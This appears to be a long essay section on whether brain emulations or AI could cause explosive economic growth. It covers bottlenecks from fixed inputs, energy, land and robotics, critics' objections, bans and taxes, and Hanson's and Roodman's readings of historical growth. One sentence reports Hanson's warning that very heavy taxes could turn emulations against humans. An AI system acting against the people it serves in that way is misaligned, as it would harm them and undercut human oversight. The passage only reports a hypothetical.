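As *X* grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks towards zero but the 0.1 remains, so output can never exceed ten times its starting level. With an elasticity of one, the formula becomes *Y* = *X*^0.9, which has no ceiling.

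The table compares the two cases, assuming that machines and emulations initially double every year, that people save a constant share of output, and that nothing wears out.

| Machines and emulations | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Growth rate | Output, elasticity 1 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62 per cent | 1 | 62 per cent |
| 10 | 5.3 | 17 per cent | 7.9 | 50 per cent |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.5 per cent | 63 | 39 per cent |
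| 1,000 | 9.9 | almost zero | 501 | 31 per cent |

The economy with the ceiling still grows very fast at first, and its output quintuples in about four years. Then growth collapses, because extra machines add little output, leaving less and less per machine to reinvest.

The ceiling on output is very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for machines and workers. If that range also applied to a fixed input with a weight of 0.1, the ceiling could be from 7 times today's output to about 5 million times.

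If a fixed input were about to limit growth, its owners' share of income would rise. In the example with a ceiling, that share is 10 per cent at the start, 53 per cent when machines and emulations have multiplied tenfold, and 92 per cent after a hundredfold increase. Trammell and Korinek report that the owners of natural resources now receive less than 5 per cent of income, with no clear rise, and conclude that a hard limit is unlikely to matter soon.

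But that evidence comes from an economy growing at about 3 per cent a year. Trammell and Korinek also note that economists usually find energy and other resources hard to replace in the short run but easier over longer periods. If output doubled every few months, firms would have little time to adapt. Fast emulated engineers might find substitutes sooner, but firms would still have to rebuild their equipment.

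### The last tasks

Partial automation creates a similar bottleneck. In a 2019 book chapter, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled production as many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Machines can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. As machines take over more tasks, people concentrate in the remaining ones.

Suppose the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and machines are so plentiful that only human labour limits output. If machines do 90 per cent of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many workers as before, which raises the earlier ceiling on output growth from tenfold to 100-fold. Under these assumptions, output rises by a factor of 1 / (share of tasks left to people)².

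The tasks still left to people always hold output back, which helps to explain why two centuries of automation have brought steady growth. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output per worker grows by about 2 per cent a year, roughly the American rate. The same reasoning applies to research that still needs people for some steps.

Emulations would change this more abruptly than ordinary software. By definition, an emulation can do the mental work of the person it copies, including work that nobody knows how to program. Under the rule above, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by four, and automating half of the rest multiplies it by four again. The last few tasks bring the largest gains, and cheap emulations would take over all the mental tasks at once.

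### How a fixed input changes long-run growth

In the 2023 version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek classify models of automation by their long-run growth. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit. In a "Type II" explosion, it rises so quickly that output would become infinite by a definite date. Infinite output is physically impossible, so a real economy could follow a Type II path only until something stopped it.

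The table applies part of their classification to emulations that can fully replace workers.

| Fixed input | Technology | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | improves at a given rate | Type I explosion |
| None | emulations do the research too | Type II explosion |
| Land, elasticity of one | improves at a given rate | steady, but faster than before |
| Land, elasticity below one | any rate, if it does not save land | no faster than without emulations |

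The third row describes Hanson's 2001 model. If hardware prices stay constant, output in his model grows at the growth rate of technology divided by the fixed input's share. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year and land's share is 5 per cent, output grows by 20 per cent a year. Without emulations, labour would also be fixed, and growth would be about 1.5 per cent. Hanson's own figure for the fixed share, 23 per cent, gives only the 4.3 per cent growth calculated earlier. The size of the fixed share therefore matters almost as much as whether workers can be copied.

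The last row comes from a model by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in which landowners eventually receive nearly all income. Even then, output could keep growing if researchers found ways to produce more from each hectare or unit of energy. Trammell and Korinek show that growth would eventually depend on that research, and would slow if its returns were as low as usually estimated.

### Bodies

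Physical work is the clearest remaining bottleneck if robot bodies are poor or expensive. If people still had to do a quarter of all tasks by hand, the rule for tasks with an elasticity of 0.5 gives a one-time 16-fold rise in output.

Hanson expected emulations with crude fingers, eyes and ears to start with work such as writing novels or doing mathematics, and to enter most trades as their bodies improved. He also suggested that an emulation could stay in one place and control a distant body. Emulations would bring human judgement and some motor skill to robot bodies, although they would have to learn to use unfamiliar limbs. Engineers would then mainly need to build good hands cheaply.

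Emulated workers would also need to build robots without much human labour. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which growth continues only if robots can make enough robots. If a robot is half as good as a person at this work, an extra year of human labour in a well-equipped robot factory must produce robots that do more than two years of work. Otherwise, robots that help to build robots cannot replace themselves, and the number of human workers caps output.

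Erdil and Besiroglu take slow progress in robotics seriously, because even a large gain in output is not explosive if it is spread over enough time. A 10,000-fold rise over 80 years would mean growth of only about 12 per cent a year. To average 30 per cent a year, the same rise would have to happen within about 35 years. They think full automation could take 30 to 40 years at the slowest, which is close to that limit.

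### Energy, heat and land

The Earth's surface receives more than 5,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use, according to Trammell and Korinek. If energy use rose in step with output, output could double about 12 times (2^12 is 4,096) before people used energy as fast as sunlight delivers it. That would take about 12 years if the economy doubled every year, and about a year if it doubled every month. If people could capture only a tenth of the sunlight, output could double about nine times.

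Nuclear power would get around the shortage of sunlight, but it would still heat the planet. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet has to become warmer to radiate more of it away. The heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which for the Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin. By a rough calculation from this rule, six doublings of energy use would warm the planet by about 0.9 degrees and nine would warm it by about 7 degrees, before counting any knock-on effects on the climate. Solar panels add much less heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

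Greater efficiency would allow more doublings, and emulations would need large gains. An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could draw 14 megawatts, about as much as a small town. At $50 a megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $6 million a year, more than 20 times what the emulation adds to output. Erdil and Besiroglu put the world's energy use at 4 × 10^13 watts, enough for about three million such emulations. All the sunlight in their estimate would power about three billion, fewer than the number of human workers today. Actual consumption would be lower, because chips bought for their memory would do little arithmetic. Even so, electricity could limit the number of emulations long before it limited factories.

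The physical limits are far higher. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computers on Earth could in principle do 10^40 operations a year, enough for 10^17 workers if each needs about as much computing as some estimates give for the brain. A detailed emulation needs thousands of times more, 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second. That would lower the limit to about 23 trillion emulations, which is still about 6,000 for every worker alive today.

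Land leaves less room for growth than energy does. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so output could double about six times if built-up land grew in proportion to it. Buildings could also be taller, and emulations need little space. Hanson imagined billions of them in one high-rise, given enough power and cooling. But mines, solar farms and factories would still take up land.

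Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that land and energy leave room for output to rise at least 100-fold, and that growth could be explosive if this happened within 20 years. But their threshold for explosive growth is 30 per cent a year, and at that rate a 100-fold rise takes about 17 and a half years. The ore supplies and building delays described earlier could slow growth well before output reaches the limits set by land and energy.

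### Work that customers want from people

Some customers may want a biological human even if an emulation does the job equally well. Computers have long been better than people at chess, but fans still pay to watch human champions. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's guess that childcare, sport, the arts and religious services might also keep human workers. They add that spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen towards zero, although motor vehicles and motorboats replaced them for most purposes.

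Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people would insist on having a human do 5 to 10 per cent of today's tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between goods is about 0.7. On these estimates, they calculate that output could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. With much less favourable assumptions (25 per cent of tasks and an elasticity of one third), output could rise only eightfold. They consider an eightfold rise enough for explosive growth if it happens in less than a decade, although at 30 per cent a year it would take about eight years.

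Emulations would weaken the bottleneck because they would also be customers. An emulation would have no obvious reason to insist on a biological doctor or teacher, and might prefer another emulation. Hanson's 2001 model, in which people keep a fifth of labour's exponent, has slower growth partly because it leaves out these customers.

### The critics' case

The Foundation for American Innovation's essay against explosive growth accepts that AI will speed growth up, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that 30 per cent a year could last. Its first objection is that workers, like any input, have diminishing returns, as in Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrants has made an extra worker worth very little. The example explains low wages better than it explains slow growth. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants with the same skills as the local population, who do not lower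 wages once the country has built enough extra capital for them to use. For emulations, the question is again whether machines could multiply as fast as workers, and whether anything else is scarce.

Its second objection is that gains from scale in one business need not appear in the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more productive as it grows, but customers eventually tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza do little to improve hamburger production. This is a good reason to distrust estimates from single industries such as computing. It is a weaker objection to the return to research of 0.32, which economists estimated for the whole economy, though nobody knows whether that figure would hold after output had grown a hundredfold.

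The Foundation for American Innovation also expects spending to shift towards whatever remains hard to automate. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who explained why services such as live entertainment take up a growing share of spending. Televisions, for example, have become cheap while childcare has become expensive. Machines can already pour coffee, yet a barista in Washington earned over $17 an hour in 2023, while an average worker in India earned $2 to $3. Rich customers also have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy.

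Emulations would partly solve this problem, since each copy is another customer with its own time to consume. But according to the essay, an uploaded person could own 1,000 virtual cars for the price of the electricity, so demand for real goods might collapse. Measured output would then grow much more slowly than the number of satisfied customers. Hanson expects selection to favor emulations that save, which would work against this effect.

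The last objection is about institutions. China grew about 10 per cent a year by catching up with richer countries, and the Foundation for American Innovation doubts that property rights and other institutions in a country already at the frontier could survive growth several times as fast. It points out that migrants from poor countries close more than 40 per cent of the wage gap as soon as they arrive in the United States, which suggests that technology and institutions matter more than the workers themselves. This also supports the case for emulations, because if moving to a rich country makes workers much more productive, a copied worker who starts there should be productive too, provided that the institutions keep working as the population multiplies.

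### How much weight the objections deserve

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth, assuming that AI can do most or all work.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10 to 33 per cent | The gains would make lasting worldwide limits hard to keep |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10 to 33 per cent | Today's use is far below the limits |
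| Automation takes decades | 10 to 33 per cent | The last tasks bring the largest gains |
| AI does not reliably do what people want | 10 to 33 per cent | People would probably have to keep only a modest share of tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10 to 33 per cent | Past errors have been small, with no consistent direction |
| Research proves harder than expected | 1 to 10 per cent | More workers could bring fast growth without new ideas |
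| Customers insist on human work | 1 to 10 per cent | Such work is too small a share of the economy |
| Earlier inventions did not speed growth up | 1 to 10 per cent | None of them let investment expand labour |
| Physics sets a limit | 1 to 10 per cent | The limit is too distant to matter this century |

If the nine objections were independent and each had the midpoint probability of its range, there would be only about a one-in-four chance that none of them prevented explosive growth. But Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", because several objections depend on the same facts. For example, a low elasticity of substitution would strengthen the objections about robots, reliability and human services.

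Their estimate for fixed inputs starts from the historical record. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since the first farming societies, and one new bottleneck has appeared, when population stopped growing with output. Applying a simple statistical rule to this record gives a 40 per cent chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth rises tenfold. They lower the figure because they cannot identify an input scarce enough to be that bottleneck. One past case is very little evidence, so the 40 per cent figure shows little more than that unexpected limits do occur.

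Two of the nine objections look weaker for emulations. An emulation would be about as reliable as the person it copies, and employers already know how to manage people. It would also have all of that person's mental skills from the start. The objection about shortages looks stronger, because the figures above suggest that emulations would need far more energy than efficient software.

### Bans, limits and taxes

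Governments could create a bottleneck on purpose. A law might forbid brain scanning, limit the number of copies, or reserve jobs such as judging and surgery for biological people. A limit on copies would make labour a fixed input again. If the law allowed nine emulations for each human worker, the workforce could grow tenfold, and output could too once the stock of machines had grown in proportion. Growth would then slow to the rate that improving technology could sustain.

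Hanson expected strong political opposition because voters already objected to competition from foreign workers. He argued that a ban in one country would only delay the change, because without a world government or a firm agreement among many countries, somebody else would eventually develop emulations. If countries with a quarter of world output banned emulations and grew by 3 per cent a year while the others doubled their output annually, the first group would produce about 1 per cent of the total after five years.

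There is some historical evidence that bans on spreading a technology are hard to enforce. Erdil and Besiroglu write that Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and firms to export machinery. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, people smuggled out workers, machines and drawings anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. A brain scan would be easier to smuggle than machinery because it is a computer file, though a large one.

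At first, however, emulations would be unusually easy to regulate. Scanning a human brain would probably cost tens of billions of dollars, and each copy would need thousands of chips and several megawatts of power. Only a few countries could pay for the first scan or make the chips, so an agreement among them might hold for years. The agreement would become harder to enforce as hardware became cheaper, and much harder once a working scan existed outside government control.

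Hanson preferred taxes to bans. Emulations would raise total wealth, so a government could tax them and their copies and compensate the people whose wages fell. Wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but still faster than without emulations. In the earlier Ramsey example, output grew by about 32 per cent a year. If people spent the tax proceeds, a 20 per cent tax on investors' returns would lower growth to about 25 per cent, and a 50 per cent tax would lower it to 13 per cent.

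Hanson saw two difficulties. Politicians often fail to identify the people who lose from a change, and a tax on emulations would take money from poor copies to support comparatively rich humans. Taxing copies with little to spare would also raise the wage at which another copy was worth making. He also warned that very heavy taxes could turn emulations against humans.

Computers would keep improving during a ban on emulation, so copies would be cheaper and could run faster when it ended. Hanson expected this to make the change more sudden. He also expected it to be more unequal, because copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every job before anyone else could compete. This argument applies only once the ban is all that prevents emulation. Starting from today's hardware, the average worker would not be worth copying for about 20 years, so a ban that ended before then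 would reduce growth only slightly. It would also give people time to buy the assets Hanson recommended.

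## What past changes in growth suggest

The estimates so far depend on assumptions about the price of an emulation, the productivity of factories and the returns to research. Hanson also makes an argument from history that doesn't rely on these assumptions. World output has grown at a fairly steady rate for very long periods, but the rate has jumped far higher at least twice. If it jumped by a similar factor again, output would double in weeks. This projection doesn't depend on emulations, which are Hanson's best guess at what could cause the next jump.

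### Eras of steady growth

Hanson set out the argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which he revised in 2000. His main source was the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world output over time. DeLong estimated ancient output from population, since most people then lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with newer ones that begin with about 10,000 early humans two million years ago. The resulting series has 54 data points.

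Hanson then fitted formulas that combine several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. The slowest-growing quantity is the largest at first, but a faster-growing one eventually overtakes it. Total output therefore grows steadily for a long time, speeds up while the faster-growing quantity takes over, and then grows steadily again at the higher rate. He calls each period of steady growth a growth mode.

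His first formula simply adds four such quantities. The second, which he prefers, uses three and joins an old mode *x* to a new mode *y* by

output = (*x*^a + *y*^a)^(1/a)

If *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger *a* makes the switch more sudden, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting *a* is 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other grow.

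| Era | Doubling time, first formula | Doubling time, second formula | Speed-up over previous era, second formula | Doublings during the era, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years | – | about 16 |
| Foragers | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farmers | 860 years | 909 years | about 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | – | – | – |
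| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 140-fold | over 9.2 by 2000 |

The top row tracks the size of the largest animal brains, not output, and Hanson includes it only for comparison. He could not say what the 58-year mode was. The second formula does not need that mode because it treats the industrial transition as slow and unfinished. If so, the 15-year doubling time of the late twentieth century was a halfway stage, and growth would keep speeding up until output doubled every 6.3 years.

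Both formulas fit with average errors of under 2 per cent, but each has eight adjustable parameters. A single smoothly accelerating curve with fewer parameters has an average error of 10 per cent and reaches infinity in 2004.

Hanson thinks a new growth mode probably starts as a small, fast-growing sector. Most such sectors slow down when they reach the limits of the surrounding economy, but very rarely one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match it. His example is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. A similar sector today would already be growing at the next era's pace. Hanson pointed to computer hardware, which had doubled every one to two years, and sales of AI computing power have recently doubled about every nine months. If one of these came to dominate the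 economy, output would double in roughly a year, much longer than the weeks he estimates by comparing eras.

### Projecting the next jump

Hanson turns the table into a forecast by assuming that the next speed-up will resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He illustrates the 2.3-week case with a transition that starts in 2041. Growth that year would be only slightly above normal, but by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

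Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum made the forecast better known. In it, he described two transitions, with speed-ups of 250-fold and 60-fold, and concluded that an economy now doubling every 15 years would soon double "in somewhere from a week to a month". But his figures give a longer time, since 15 years is about three weeks when divided by 250 and three months when divided by 60. The range of a week to a month follows only from the 6.3-year doubling time, which the world economy has never reached. Applied to the recent doubling time of 20 to 23 years, the same speed-ups give one to four and a half months.

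The first formula gives a much wider range. It splits the industrial speed-up into two smaller ones, of 15-fold and 4-fold. If the next speed-up resembled the 15-fold one, output would double every year, and if it resembled the 4-fold one, every four years. A forecast that output will double in weeks therefore depends on counting the whole industrial revolution as one event.

Two past transitions are also too few to predict the next one precisely. If speed-ups are random draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then after speed-ups of 60-fold and 250-fold, a standard 80 per cent range for the third runs from about 3-fold to over 5,000-fold. A doubling time of 15 years could therefore fall to anywhere between five and a half years and one day.

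Hanson's estimates have changed over time. In a June 1998 email, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he wrote that the next doubling time might be between one month and four years and that the change might come within 50 years. An essay from the same month, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), put fast growth about a century and a half away. By December 2000, the abstract of his growth-mode paper said the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century. A later post on Overcoming Bias gives a doubling time of about a month.

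That post also lists other regularities. The typical size of a social group rose from thirty among foragers to a thousand among farmers and a million in industrial societies. Each size is roughly the square of the one before, so the next would be a trillion. Each era also has a characteristic cycle that lasts a quarter to a third of its doubling time, such as ice ages for foragers and the business cycle for industry. Hanson calls the forecasts he draws from these patterns very rough guesses. Comparing enough features of three eras will turn up some patterns by chance, so these add little to the case.

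### Why Hanson expects emulations

The historical record does not identify the cause of the next jump. Hanson arrives at emulations by elimination, starting from the observation that labour is the only input large enough to matter. Machines have so far taken over jobs a few at a time, but he gives a reason to expect a sudden change with emulations. An emulation would have about the same strengths and weaknesses as a person, so once it was cheap enough for one job it would be cheap enough for most of them.

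The economist Arnold Kling doubted this step in a 2008 Econlib post. He did not think anyone could build a brain emulator, because a brain depends on its body's physical experience, such as learning to catch a baseball. One reader answered that the emulation would already have that experience, because it would be copied from a brain that had lived in a body. This reply is convincing for skills the person already had, though the emulation would still need a body with the right limbs to use them.

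Someone could accept the historical argument but expect designed AI, not emulations, to cause the next speedup in growth. AI that could do most jobs would replace human labor just as broadly, and on present trends it looks likely to come first.

### What has happened since

Several of Hanson's dates for the next growth mode have already passed. His preferred formula put it in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial era lasted as many doublings as the farming or foraging era. The first formula gave 1963, 2032 and 2066. In 2008 he described the transition as apparently overdue. He offered 2075 as an alternative if industry lasted 16 doublings, as brain growth had, and counted ten so far. Six more at 15 years each would take until about 2100, so a transition in 2075 would require growth to speed up first. At the recent pace, they would take until at least 2130.

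Growth has not sped up. World output rose by 3.5 per cent in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1 per cent for 2026. Hanson's preferred formula implies about 5.7 per cent for 2025. In that formula, the industrial mode overtakes the old one in 2020, when growth is about 5.5 per cent a year, halfway between the two modes' rates.

Part of the difference comes from the data. About three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. To allow for this, DeLong (1998) "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per person since then by four. Over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, which official statistics leave out. The adjustment helps explain why Hanson's figure of 15 years is shorter than the usual estimates. Even with it, the formula would still overestimate growth by about one and a half percentage points.

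Hanson tested the formulas by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The first predicted that output would rise 35-fold during the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in DeLong's series. The second, which he prefers, predicted a 22-fold rise. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. But its later failure was in predicting a growth rate, since output has shown no sign of moving towards doubling every six years.

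The 2000 version of the paper also repeated a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil that a desktop computer would match the raw computing ability of a human brain in about the mid-2020s. Computers might then replace most human labour, and Hanson's early model of machine intelligence suggested that output would double in about a year or even less. A 2005 Econlib discussion of Kurzweil's ideas included a projection of 14 per cent annual productivity growth in the decade ending in 2025.

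The hardware forecast was not far off. A single AI chip can in theory do as much arithmetic as Hanson assumed for a brain, although it costs far more than a desktop computer. The predicted growth did not follow, because computers still cannot do most people's jobs. This is evidence against the predicted date and against the idea that computing power alone would be enough, but it does not test what would happen to growth if machines could do those jobs.

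### One long acceleration

Other researchers see a single, gradual trend in the same record. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates have risen roughly in line with the size of the economy. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that uses DeLong's figures without the adjustment for new goods, lists how many years each doubling of output has taken since the year 0: 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The list does not look like a long steady era followed by a jump, although it covers only the last two doublings before industry.

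David Roodman, then at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, worked this reading out most carefully. The model in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) is, apart from random shocks and a small term for wear,

growth rate = constant × (output)^0.55

In the model fitted to data since 10,000 BC, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. An endless series of doublings therefore takes only a little over three times as long as the first (1 + 0.68 + 0.47 + …), and output reaches infinity at a finite date. The median estimate of that date is 2047.

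The random shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman simulated 10,000 alternative histories, and the real one mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles. The infinite outcome is practically certain in the fitted model, though he had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible.

The model fits the modern period poorly. When Roodman fitted it only to data before each date, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions, and output since 1990 was low. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which is some support for Hanson. A smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 would also have growth of 8 to 9 per cent in 2026, more than twice the actual rate. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000, the median date for reaching infinity was 2031, so 19 more years of ordinary growth delayed it by 16 years.

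Earlier forecasts of this kind had the same problem. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

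Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the economy may be less stable than standard growth theory and the last two centuries of growth suggest, and that it could either grow enormously or collapse. He does not expect output to become infinite. When he added natural resources that production uses up, output in one simulation shot upwards and then fell to almost nothing as the resources ran out. He thinks AI is the most likely cause of a new acceleration.

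On Hanson's reading, growth in an emulation economy would jump to its new rate within a few years, while on Roodman's it would have to pass through every rate in between. If Roodman is right, output starting from growth of 3.3 per cent would have to become more than 20,000 times as large before it doubled every month. History therefore supports a monthly doubling early in an emulation economy only if Hanson is right about separate eras.

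### How far anyone can trust the data

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) finds very little support for steady acceleration before modern times. Garfinkel is confident that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long-running trend. He also finds most of the older data extremely unreliable. As far as he can tell, the population figures that Kremer used for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

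Hanson and Roodman both rely on *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for that period. Other sources would not help much. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six sets of long-run population estimates and calls the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". The estimates mostly agree, but Roodman points out that this is because they copy and adjust earlier figures.

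The oldest population figures are less reliable. Hanson's figure of half a million people 750,000 years ago comes from a 1984 calculation that multiplies an inhabited area by a population density. Roodman repeated the multiplication and got 9.65 million. He wrote to Kenneth Weiss, who made the calculation, and Weiss readily supposed that the paper contained an error. The starting figure of 10,000 people is a genetic estimate of how many had descendants alive today, so the total population may have been much larger.

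Hanson's finding that growth rates differed greatly between eras is fairly safe from these errors. Doubling or halving the population estimate for the start of farming would change that era's average doubling time by only about 15 per cent, because output doubled more than seven times during the era. The older estimates that Roodman prefers for foragers give a doubling time of about 200,000 years, close to Hanson's. It is much less certain that growth was steady within each era, which Hanson's argument also requires.

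Hanson proposes a test of his growth model in his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*. If farming resembled industry, growth should have risen smoothly from about 100,000 years ago, without the sudden leap in human behaviour that many archaeologists once believed happened 50,000 years ago. He cites finds that fit this, including signs of stone-tipped spears about 200,000 years earlier than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that resembles much later farming villages. Gradual change would also fit Roodman's model, so the finds do little to distinguish between the two models.

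The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, because the result would change if the population estimate for the year 1 were off by half. But he thought this mostly removed evidence on both sides. The data since 1500 are better, and he thought continuous acceleration fit them far more closely than a few eras of steady growth. He added that a model with several separate eras has more adjustable parameters, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Garfinkel's test is also stricter than necessary. He checks whether the growth rate rose in proportion to output, but in Roodman's model the rate rises more slowly than that and growth still accelerates.

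Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) calls the historical record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. This seems fair for the last few centuries, but Garfinkel's view that we know little about growth in earlier periods is hard to dispute.

### Can output double that fast?

Caplan wrote on Econlib that a monthly doubling of the economy is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson has nothing like the extraordinary evidence it needs. He is right that the evidence for a monthly doubling is weak, since it consists of two past transitions and a doubling time of 6.3 years that the economy never reached. But he also makes the much stronger claim that bottlenecks will rule out a doubling in a year whatever happens with AI.

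Past experience is a poor basis for that claim. The doubling that ended in about 1570 had taken 600 years, and someone living then could have found a doubling in 15 years just as absurd. Kling similarly told a reader of his 2008 post that growth over the previous 50 years was ridiculously fast by the standards of 1500. Hanson argues that it would be foolish either to expect every past pattern to continue or to ignore the patterns we have.

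Another of Kling's readers objected that the comparison was unfair because the earlier leap took people from almost nothing to something, while the next one starts from a rich economy and so cannot be as large in percentage terms. He also thought that people who extend the trend ignore natural limits. This is a good objection to assuming another 60-fold speed-up, but we can't tell from it where the limits are.

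The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Caplan which part of the infrastructure could not double in a year, however far technology advanced. Caplan's post did not name one. If the earlier estimates from factory output, which put the doubling time at about a year, are too optimistic, there must be a specific bottleneck, such as the power supply or chip factories. The same estimates are evidence against a monthly doubling with present methods, so they support Caplan on that narrower question.

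Hanson's forecast would be easier to judge if it gave a narrower range of dates. One reader of *Testing My Growth Model* complained that "within a century or so" was hardly a prediction, because if growth took off in 2130, most people who had heard the forecast would be dead.
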